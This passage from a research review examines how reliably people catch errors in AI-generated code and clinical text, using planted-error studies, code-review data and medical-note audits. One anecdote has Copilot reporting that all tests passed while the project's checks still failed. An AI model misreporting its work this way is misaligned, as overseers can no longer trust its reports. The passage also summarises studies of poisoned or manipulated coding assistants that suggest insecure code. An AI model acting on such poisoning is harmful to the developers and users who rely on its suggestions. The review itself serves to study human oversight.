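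The threshold can also move for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They kept the evidence the same but varied the accompanying account of how thoroughly the recommendation had supposedly been checked. The judges caught nearly every error at every level of detail, but one wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when they came with no account and 96% when they came with the most elaborate one.

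Where should the threshold be? Peh and colleagues give the standard answer, which is to flag a draft when what the reviewer sees is at least β times as likely in a faulty draft as in a sound one, with

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The harm from a mistake here includes the lost benefit of the correct decision. The first reviewer's threshold is the best one if a miss does about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. If errors became ten times rarer and the harms stayed the same, the best threshold would rise so far that the reviewer would catch fewer than 1% of the faulty drafts. Keeping the old threshold would make sense only if a miss did about 28 times as much harm as a false alarm, which could easily be true for an invented aspirin allergy but not for a clumsy sentence in a memo.

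### Adding a second reviewer

One way to raise a low catch rate is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faulty drafts and their misses are independent, both miss a given faulty draft with probability m². With a miss rate of 67%, that is 45%, so a second reviewer would cut escaped errors in the first example from 67 to 45.

Reviewers' misses are seldom independent, because an error that fools one person often fools the next. If r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss becomes

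m² + r·m(1 − m).

At r = 0, the two reviewers' misses are independent, and at r = 1, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed. At r = 0.5, both miss 56% of the faulty drafts, and the second reviewer catches 11 more errors instead of the 22 at r = 0. For comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between different AI reviewers in which planted errors they detected.

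The extra catches come with more false alarms. If one objection is enough to withdraw a draft and the reviewers' false alarms are independent, the number of sound drafts flagged rises from 45 to 88. Requiring both reviewers to object would nearly eliminate false alarms, but independent reviewers would then catch only 11% of the faulty drafts, far fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 mammograms from Dutch breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists had read each mammogram without knowing the other's opinion. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. A further 162 cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds.

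These numbers allow a rough estimate of r. Suppose that all 162 later cancers were visible on the mammograms and that both readers were equally good. The first reader would then have missed 244 of 860 cancers, or 28%. If the readers' misses were independent, both would have missed only about 69 cancers, so 162 implies a correlation of about 0.5. Some of the later cancers had probably not yet appeared at screening, and if only half were visible, the correlation falls below 0.4. The second reader was still useful, and Coolen and colleagues recommend double reading. For other kinds of scan, *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* reports better detection of lung nodules in chest scans, but little clear gain and more false positives in some abdominal scans.

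Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the errors are omissions that nobody can see from the draft, and that each reviewer misses 34% of the rest. The average miss rate is again 67%, and two reviewers would both miss 56% of the errors, as they did at r = 0.5. Five reviewers would still miss about half, compared with about 14% if their misses were independent.

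Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions failed together more often than expected by chance. Later work found that having several versions could still help, but less than if their failures were independent. For AI code review, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a different reviewer is not enough without a specification to check the code against. In the example above, a list of what the draft should contain would let a reviewer find some of the omissions that are otherwise invisible.

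### More output, more errors

The residual error rate is an average per accepted draft, so the total number of errors also depends on the number of drafts. Out of N drafts, Np(1 − h) are faulty and escape review. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while its output triples from 1,000 drafts to 3,000, and the catch rate stays at 33%, the number of faulty drafts that escape rises from 67 to about 100. The total rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than p(1 − h) shrinks.

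That calculation assumes that reviewing time triples too. Nie and Ye (2026) note in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that in scientific discovery AI can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them. If the same person has to read three times as many drafts in the same hours, Lijo's search curve implies that a 33% catch rate would drop to about 12.5%. The reviewer would then miss about 131 faulty drafts, nearly twice as many as before the AI improved.

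Whether the error rate or the total number of errors matters more depends on who is affected. A patient whose doctor uses the improved scribe is less likely to have an error in any particular note. People who maintain a shared database or a large program have to deal with all the errors that accumulate there, so they could be worse off. But they may also have gained 2,000 useful drafts, which the error count doesn't include.

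### What the filter leaves out

The filter counts every faulty draft as one error, however harmful it is. Suppose 10 of the 100 faulty drafts contain a dangerous mistake and the other 90 a trivial one. A reviewer who catches all 10 dangerous mistakes and 23 trivial ones has a catch rate of 33%, the same as a reviewer who catches 33 trivial mistakes and no dangerous ones. Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often an AI tool fails, how serious each kind of failure is, and how likely someone is to catch it, but that there is hardly any evidence on the last two. A more useful version of the filter would apply a separate catch rate to each kind of error and weight missed errors by the harm they cause.

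Treating review as a filter also leaves out any comparison with the same work done without AI, which contains errors too. Lijo suggests measuring the time a tool saves and the extra errors it lets through, then calculating how long each error would have to take to deal with to cancel out the time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

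The filter also treats the share of faulty drafts as fixed before review begins, although the prospect of review can change it. A junior lawyer who knows that a partner will look up every citation may check them all before handing over the brief. The partner then catches nothing, so the review looks worthless even though it prevented the errors. The prospect of review can also lead to more errors in the draft if the junior lawyer leaves the checking to the partner. Coolen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since the radiologists knew that a colleague would also read every mammogram and might have read differently if they had been the only reader.

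## How reliably do people catch errors in AI-generated code?

Nobody has yet reliably measured how often developers catch errors when they review AI-generated code. Fifty years of research on how well people review each other's code gives a rough idea of what to expect. For AI-written code, the evidence comes mainly from experiments on related tasks, maintainers' judgments of AI patches, and reviewers' comments on pull requests.

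### The record with human-written code

Michael Fagan of IBM published some of the earliest figures in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). In his method, about four people study the code separately and then meet for up to two hours to review it together. A trained moderator runs the meeting and later checks that the author has fixed the errors they found. In one business program, inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors discovered during development, and testing found the rest.

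The true catch rate was probably lower, because the total leaves out errors that nobody discovered. Few teams now inspect code this way, and a reviewer usually reads a pull request alone, between other tasks.

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Yet only about 14% of the 570 review comments they sorted concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Twice as many suggested ways to improve code that already worked. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues note in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) that later research also found that most of the changes developers make after a review affect structure and documentation.

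If few review comments are about defects, reviewers may have missed many, or the code may have contained few. Anne Edmundson and colleagues measured the catch rate more directly in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), by hiring 30 freelance developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven confirmed vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.3 of them on average, or about 33%. Nobody found all seven, and about a fifth found none.

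More experienced developers did no better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, as one would expect if some had a lower threshold for reporting a problem. All 30 knew they were looking for security flaws, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to watch for every kind of error. But they didn't know the application, and a colleague who did might have done better.

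### Experiments with planted errors

The obvious way to test how well people catch errors in AI-generated code is to plant errors in AI-written pull requests and have developers review them as they usually do. Hardly anyone has published such a study. Two studies from 2026 come close but measure something else.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in four Python files and tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners who reviewed them. They wanted to know whether people read code differently when it is labeled as AI-written, so they didn't count how many faults each person found. They told the participants that nobody would assess their performance.

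In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked students and professional developers to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers had checked that all the fixes worked, so the study couldn't test whether people catch errors, but it does offer a rough measure of attention. It included eight easy questions about the patches, such as the name of a newly added method. Of the 119 people who agreed to the use of their answers, 26 got at least five wrong, and the researchers excluded them. All 14 professionals passed. Some of the students probably took part mainly for bonus points on their course, but reviewers at work can also have reasons to finish quickly.

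Other researchers have tested whether developers notice flaws planted in an assistant's suggestions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) gave programming tasks to 30 professional developers. Ten used a ChatGPT-like assistant, ten used a code-completion tool, and ten used neither. Both tools suggested insecure code. Depending on the flaw, seven to nine of the ten developers with the ChatGPT-like assistant put the planted flaw into their programs, compared with three or four of the ten with code completion.

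The catch rate with the ChatGPT-like assistant was between 10% and 30%, assuming everyone who avoided a flaw had noticed it. These developers were writing programs, though, and might have looked harder if asked to review a colleague's work. Many developers working without a tool also wrote insecure code, including 90% of them on one part of the tasks.

Warning developers that an AI suggestion is insecure helps, but not enough to rely on. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords that attackers can crack quickly. Of the developers warned that the assistant's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak method. They believed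 it was secure, and many said they were confident in their choice.

The largest planted-error study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), involved 917 students in an introductory programming course who prompted an AI model to write code. Whenever the model's code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as counting each negative number twice or sorting a list in the wrong order. The system then ran tests and showed the students that the code had failed.

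When students first responded to a planted bug by editing the code by hand, they got it working 92% of the time without asking the model again, compared with 63% for faulty code the model had produced itself. The median repair changed 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for the model's own. The two rates don't show that one kind of mistake is easier to notice, because the planted bugs were in otherwise correct programs, while the model's own errors often came from misunderstanding the task. Even beginners can usually repair a small fault once they know it exists, but a reviewer who approves faulty code has usually had no failing test to reveal the fault.

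Surveys show that developers miss errors, but not how often. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 115 of 116 respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they read every line before running the code. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53), but they may also differ in their experience or in the work they give to AI.

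### Security with and without an assistant

The best-known study in this area is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023) by Neil Perry and colleagues. They asked 47 students and professionals, some of whom had an AI assistant, to complete five security-related programming tasks. Participants with the assistant generally wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who were more sceptical of the assistant and worded their requests precisely produced fewer vulnerabilities.

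The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. Later studies haven't consistently found the same harm. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues ran an experiment with 58 students and found that those with AI help produced security bugs at most 10% more often than those without it. Owura Asare and colleagues found that 25 participants wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on the harder of two tasks, and about equally secure code with or without it on the easier one.

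Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger test with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. They asked them to build a small web application and pay attention to security. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Among the programs that worked, the average security scores were 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5, respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

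In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), 80 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords. Explicitly telling developers to store the passwords securely improved the results, and also telling them to use AI didn't weaken that effect.

Perry's finding is therefore a poor guide to current tools. It is also weak evidence about review, because the study measured the security of programs that people wrote with an assistant and didn't count the errors that reviewers caught. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (2026), the software consultant Thomas Depierre argues that reviewers of AI code may find fewer defects while feeling more confident that they found them all. He doesn't name the study behind this claim. If he means Perry's, that study didn't test it. But Depierre is right that nobody has shown that people review AI code as well as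 they review code by other people.

The later, more favourable studies have the same limitation, because the security of a finished program depends on both the AI's suggestions and the developer's checking. A better model could raise the average score even if developers caught a smaller share of its mistakes.

### What maintainers find after the tests pass

Automated tests catch many errors, so the value of human review depends on what people notice that tests miss. The best evidence comes from *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether an AI system has solved each one. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether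 they would accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

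Maintainers rejected some patches for functional errors that the tests had missed. These patches did not fix the reported problem, or they fixed it but broke something else. Maintainers rejected others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality.

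METR's results are good evidence that review adds something to tests, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody planted the errors. METR also didn't report an independent check of each objection. The 32% rejection rate for human patches probably overstates how often the maintainers raised false alarms. They rated those patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, and reasonable reviewers can disagree about the last 10%. Some of the patches may also have had real faults that the original reviewers missed or accepted.

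The conditions differed from ordinary review in ways that could have skewed the results in either direction. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them less suspicious. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, a common reason to send a pull request back. The patches were single attempts, whereas in ordinary use an agent could revise its code after feedback.

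The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. FrontierCode, a later benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests code against maintainers' standards. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and specifying what they would require before merging a solution. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on the benchmark's second version, the highest score in its comparison. Code from current models therefore still often falls short of maintainers' standards.

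### What reviewers say about agents' pull requests

Comments on real pull requests show what people notice outside experiments. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests made by four coding agents before August 2025. They sorted a sample of 340 human comments by subject and compared each project's most active developers with its occasional contributors.

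| Subject of comment | Most active developers | Occasional contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Functional errors | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Structure, style, documentation and other ways to make code easier to maintain | 52.8% | 59.3% |
| Questions and design discussion | 14.7% | 13.5% |

Reviewers of AI-generated code point out errors, but most of their comments concern how the code will fit into the project and how easy it will be to change. In one case, a reviewer told the agent to use a different existing function throughout a file, because the one it chose returned all platforms instead of only those the project included. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in reviews of human-written code.

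Cynthia and colleagues took their comments only from pull requests that a developer eventually accepted. If reviewers rejected others because of serious errors, the table understates how often they find such errors. It could also omit mistakes that reviewers raised outside code comments, for instance in a separate chat with the agent.

Other studies looked at far more comments but in less detail. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) sorted 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests into twelve themes, including security, testing, style and documentation. A language model assigned the themes, and one person checked a sample. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code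 than on human-written code. People used their comments to explain the code and share knowledge as well as to report defects. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more problems, or that agents took more attempts to fix each one.

Reviewers also tell agents things they couldn't learn from the code alone. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests gave guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its background. In another study it cites, agents working on one Python project often wrote new code when they could have reused existing code. A duplicate function would pass standard tests as long as it worked, but a maintainer who knows the project can see that it will make future changes harder.

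### Which defects do people catch?

The available evidence suggests that people catch some kinds of errors in AI-written code much more easily than others. However, no study has planted logic errors, security flaws, missing requirements and design problems in the same AI-written changes and compared the catch rates.

Small logic errors are the easiest to see, especially when the mistake is confined to one line of the diff. In their survey of research on bugs in AI-generated code, Gao and colleagues describe a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers, who considered syntax errors and other low-level bugs the easiest to find and fix. Errors that depend on how a program runs are harder to see. The occasional contributors in the sample by Cynthia and colleagues made no comments about timing problems, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once, or about how the code handled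 memory and files. The code may have contained few such errors, but a reviewer who reads it without running it could easily miss them.

Security flaws seem harder to catch. They often leave the program working perfectly for an ordinary user, so trying it out doesn't reveal them. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, the share of working programs that had a vulnerability varied widely from one vulnerability to another, as the table shows.

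| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection: an attacker can slip commands into a database request | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting: an attacker can plant code in a page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery: the site can't tell whether the user meant to send a request | 96% | 93% | 96% |

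Developers with Gemini stored passwords more safely, but almost everyone in all three groups left out protection against request forgery, even though the instructions told them to consider security. Neither the AI nor the developers using it usually caught the omission. Developers usually have to add this protection deliberately, and nothing on the screen looks wrong without it.

Missing requirements pose the same difficulty more generally, but METR's maintainers had the reported problem in front of them, which helps explain how they could spot patches that passed the tests without solving it. In the poll Gao and colleagues describe, practitioners also found misunderstandings the hardest bugs to fix, because they had to ask the model again or rewrite much of the code by hand.

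Reviewers comment mostly on design and maintainability, where they most clearly add to automated tests. They know which functions the project already has and which shortcuts have caused trouble before. But they may not catch most design problems, because a poor structure may look reasonable in one pull request and cause problems only after several later changes build on it.

### Approval is not detection

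Many studies use acceptance as a sign of quality because GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, records it automatically. Acceptance shows that somebody merged the change, but not whether they examined it or would have noticed an error. Of the 6,819 accepted pull requests in the study by Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,501, or 22%, had any review comments. Developers merged about three-quarters without changing the agent's code. Reviewers may have read many of these carefully and found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones they read.

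Some developers also merged agent-written changes without running the automated checks that reviewers often depend on. Occasional contributors ran no checks on 19% of the agent-written changes they accepted, compared with 11% for the most active developers.

A person can also notice an error and approve the change anyway. In one case from the same study, a contributor asked Copilot to move a set of tests to a new format. Copilot reported that all the tests were passing, but the project's automated checks still failed, and the contributor told it so. After further attempts the main checks passed, and the contributor accepted the change while two other checks were still failing.

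It is often unclear whether anyone independent looked at the code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. This developer knows what they asked for, which helps them spot missing requirements, but they may share the assumptions behind a badly worded request. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes appear to receive more independent review than human-written ones if this developer counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author.

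The same study found an encouraging rise in human review of agents' work. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that developers merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written code. These figures don't measure how carefully developers reviewed the code or what they found.

Researchers can judge the results of review without relying on approval by tracking code after it is merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs from their fixes back to the changes that introduced them. It found no sign that agents' pull requests were more likely than human ones to cause later bugs, and the agents' record appeared to improve over time. Better review and better models could both be part of the reason. However, the method counts only bugs that someone later found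 and fixed, and there has been less time to find bugs in recent changes.

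## How reliably do people catch errors in AI-generated text?

When a code reviewer misses an error, a failing test or a crash may still expose it, but text rarely has such a safeguard. A letter with the wrong dose reads as smoothly as one with the right dose, so catching the error depends largely on the person who reads the letter before it is sent. Most of the evidence on how often reviewers catch errors in text comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors and measured how many reviewers noticed. Few studies of this kind exist for code.

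### Patient messages with planted errors

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it or sends it unchanged.

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area to each review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs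 of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Because the average is so close to that minimum, the physicians must have overlooked the typo about as often as the possible blood clot. Only one physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one faulty reply.

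Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. That leaves roughly four to eight who edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that tracked only whether its doctors edit AI drafts would have counted those edited messages as properly reviewed.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance, 80% thought the tool reduced their mental workload, and 70% considered the drafts accurate. Fifteen of the 20 physicians considered the drafts safe to use, though at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a message with an error in it.

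Twenty physicians from one hospital system are a small sample. If five of the 20 catch an error, that result alone is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The study also tested only four AI errors, and a different four might have been much easier to spot. The finding that most physicians miss most errors of this kind is still fairly secure, because most of the physicians missed each of the four.

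The simulated setting could also have skewed the results in either direction. The patients were fictional, so nobody would come to harm if a physician skimmed a draft. A family doctor might also remember something about a real child that made the draft look wrong. But the physicians knew that researchers would examine their replies, and doctors at work may have less time and more interruptions.

Doctors may edit more at work than they did in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the AI drafts and almost always needed to edit those they did use. This makes it less likely that 40% of faulty drafts are sent unedited in practice. But doctors may not catch more of the errors, since Biro's physicians often edited a message without correcting the mistake.

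### Clinicians with the source beside them

The physicians in Biro's study could check the reply only against the patient's message and their own medical knowledge. Someone who can compare a summary with the record it came from should be better able to catch errors.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians AI-generated summaries of hospital stays and of conversations between doctors and patients, together with the full source text. Each clinician reviewed 25 documents. They highlighted every source sentence they thought was important but missing from the summary, then edited the summary. In 37 of the 75 reviews, a tool flagged likely errors. The clinicians did the other 38 without the tool, so those reviews measure their unaided performance.

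In those unaided reviews, the three clinicians caught 50.4% of the omissions on average, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. They also removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the source didn't support. Each review took 11.4 minutes on average.

Only 15% of the roughly 33 sentences that a clinician marked in each document were on the researchers' list of true omissions. The clinicians may not have done as badly as this suggests, because the list itself is open to dispute. GPT-5 drew it up, using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered. When Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label a sample of documents independently, the two also disagreed with each other at times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their labels of omissions scored 0.85 for the hospital stays and 0.72 for the conversations, slightly better than their agreement with GPT-5.

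*OmitEHR* (2026) shows how much clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter. Two board-certified clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions that a program had found in 25 AI-generated summaries of hospital stays. At least one considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. A reviewer who seems to have missed an omission may therefore have seen it and decided that it didn't matter, which makes catch rates for omissions less reliable than those for, say, wrong doses.

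Fox and colleagues, who collected published figures on how often people detect omissions, call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound, with good reason. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, knew they were looking for omissions, and had the source open next to the summary. A doctor signing notes between appointments has none of these advantages. But the doctor often remembers the conversation, which can help a lot, whereas the clinicians in the experiment had never met the patients and had to work out from long records what was important.

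### Errors visible within the document

Studies report higher catch rates when the errors are evident from the text itself. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested twelve radiologists at different career stages on 100 Chinese emergency reports written by people. The researchers planted 64 errors in half of the reports and left the other half error-free.

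A radiology report describes the findings in one section and draws a conclusion, the "impression", in another. Many errors of the types the researchers planted make the two sections disagree. In one example of an omission, the findings describe fluid in the sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study". Other errors change the location of a fragment from near the left little finger to the right hand, or the size of a liver lesion from 1.2 cm to 1.2 mm. A careful reader can find all of these errors without seeing the scan.

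Shen and colleagues highlight a comparison in which two radiology residents caught 52% and 53% of all errors, while more experienced radiologists caught between 69% and 94%. The figures for omissions alone are less clear. Fox and colleagues report that the twelve readers caught between 42% and 92% of omissions, with an average of 61.8%, but according to Shen's abstract, the two residents caught only 25% and 50% of critical omissions. The two papers may count omissions differently, so 42% is not a reliable lower limit until their figures are reconciled.

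Shen and colleagues cite earlier radiology studies in which detection rates varied similarly widely. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of errors in general radiology reports in one study, while readers of head CT reports caught 33% to 69% of factual errors in another.

*MEDEC* is a collection of 3,848 clinical texts for testing error detection, each containing one error or none. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) built most of the texts from medical exam questions by writing either the right or a wrong answer into the description of the patient. The rest are real hospital notes, and medical students changed a detail such as the diagnosis in half of them. In one example, a woman develops painful, stiff hands shortly after a minor respiratory infection, and the text lists methotrexate as her treatment when the correct drug was prednisone. Nothing else in the text contradicts the prescription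 outright, so the reader needs to know which treatment fits the case.

Two doctors checked 569 of the texts and correctly judged whether a text contained an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. These accuracy rates include sound texts correctly left alone, so they don't show what share of the faulty texts each doctor caught. About 51% of the texts in the full test set contained an error. If the same was true of the 569, the first doctor could have caught as few as 60% of the faulty texts with no false alarms, or all of them while wrongly flagging 42% of the sound ones. The second could have caught as few as 45% of the faulty texts.

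Ben Abacha and colleagues also asked the doctors to identify the sentence containing the error. Their accuracy on this stricter test was about 66% and 67%. In roughly one text in seven, the first doctor rightly said something was wrong but picked the wrong sentence. A reviewer who did this would be credited with catching the faulty document, but might "correct" a sound sentence and leave the real error in place.

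Averaging these figures into one human catch rate for text would be misleading, because the tasks call on different abilities. To catch the halved paracetamol dose described earlier, for example, a reviewer has to compare the note with the conversation. The ability to spot contradictions or the medical knowledge that *MEDEC* tests would usually not be enough. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, comparing documents won't help a reader who doesn't recognise the symptoms.

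Readers could find errors without a separate source in two of the tasks, the one in *MEDEC* and Shen's main test. In both, people had planted errors in about half of the documents, so readers had good reason to be suspicious. In Biro's study, fewer than a quarter of the drafts were faulty.

### The strongest evidence that review works

The most favourable widely cited figure comes from speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools for writing medical and dental records, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It presents this as evidence about clinicians who edit and approve drafts.

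The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional medical transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared each version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

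| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. The physicians reduced the total number of errors that reached them, including harmless slips in wording, by only 29%. These are net reductions, so the true catch rates could be slightly higher if reviewers also introduced a few errors.

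This result is still encouraging, because it shows that people can remove nine out of ten serious errors from machine-written text when editing is their job and they have the original to check against. The notes were about real patients, and the researchers knew about nearly every error because they had the recordings.

The figures are much less informative about a doctor who signs an AI draft alone. Zhou and colleagues found signs that some physicians barely looked at their notes. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they mark it with a row of question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

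The errors that reached the physicians had already got past a professional transcriptionist, so they were probably harder to see. One dictation prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed*. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The remaining sentence still read as a normal prescription. The two annotators who counted errors for the study also missed some. In a sample of 33 notes, each overlooked about 22% of the errors the other had marked, although most of the errors that only one of them noticed were minor changes to ordinary words.

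Some speech-recognition errors are also easier to notice than those in a fluent AI draft. The software wrote "cereal" for "serial" and "layman will try" for the drug lamotrigine. A transcriptionist can spot such errors without medical knowledge. Language models usually produce sensible sentences even when the content is wrong, so a 91% catch rate might not apply to their mistakes.

When an AI scribe takes over the typing, it usually also eliminates the transcriptionist's review, which caught the most errors in a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues. They warned that errors might increase if hospitals left all the editing to clinicians without giving them enough time for it.

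### What clinicians find in AI-drafted notes

Error rates in unreviewed AI-drafted notes vary widely between audits. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 drafts and reported an omission in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed material in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The worst errors included a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of a diabetes drug and the omission of a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

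These error rates come from the physicians' own reviews. They rated draft notes of their own consultations, typically about four hours after the visit, so the pilot counted only the errors they noticed. The true rates were therefore probably higher, unless the physicians objected to many things that another doctor would have accepted.

Other audits measure errors in different units. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes contained invented content and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. In a study of emergency department summaries cited by Bedi and colleagues, 42% of summaries contained at least one invented statement. A small error rate per sentence can add up to a large rate per document, so these two findings are closer than they look.

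People and software can also find errors at very different rates in the same notes. In a study by Henry Bergman and colleagues, all of whom worked for the company that made the AI scribe, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-generated notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. These percentages alone don't show whether the clinicians missed the errors in about three-quarters of the flawed notes or the software flagged many notes that were correct.

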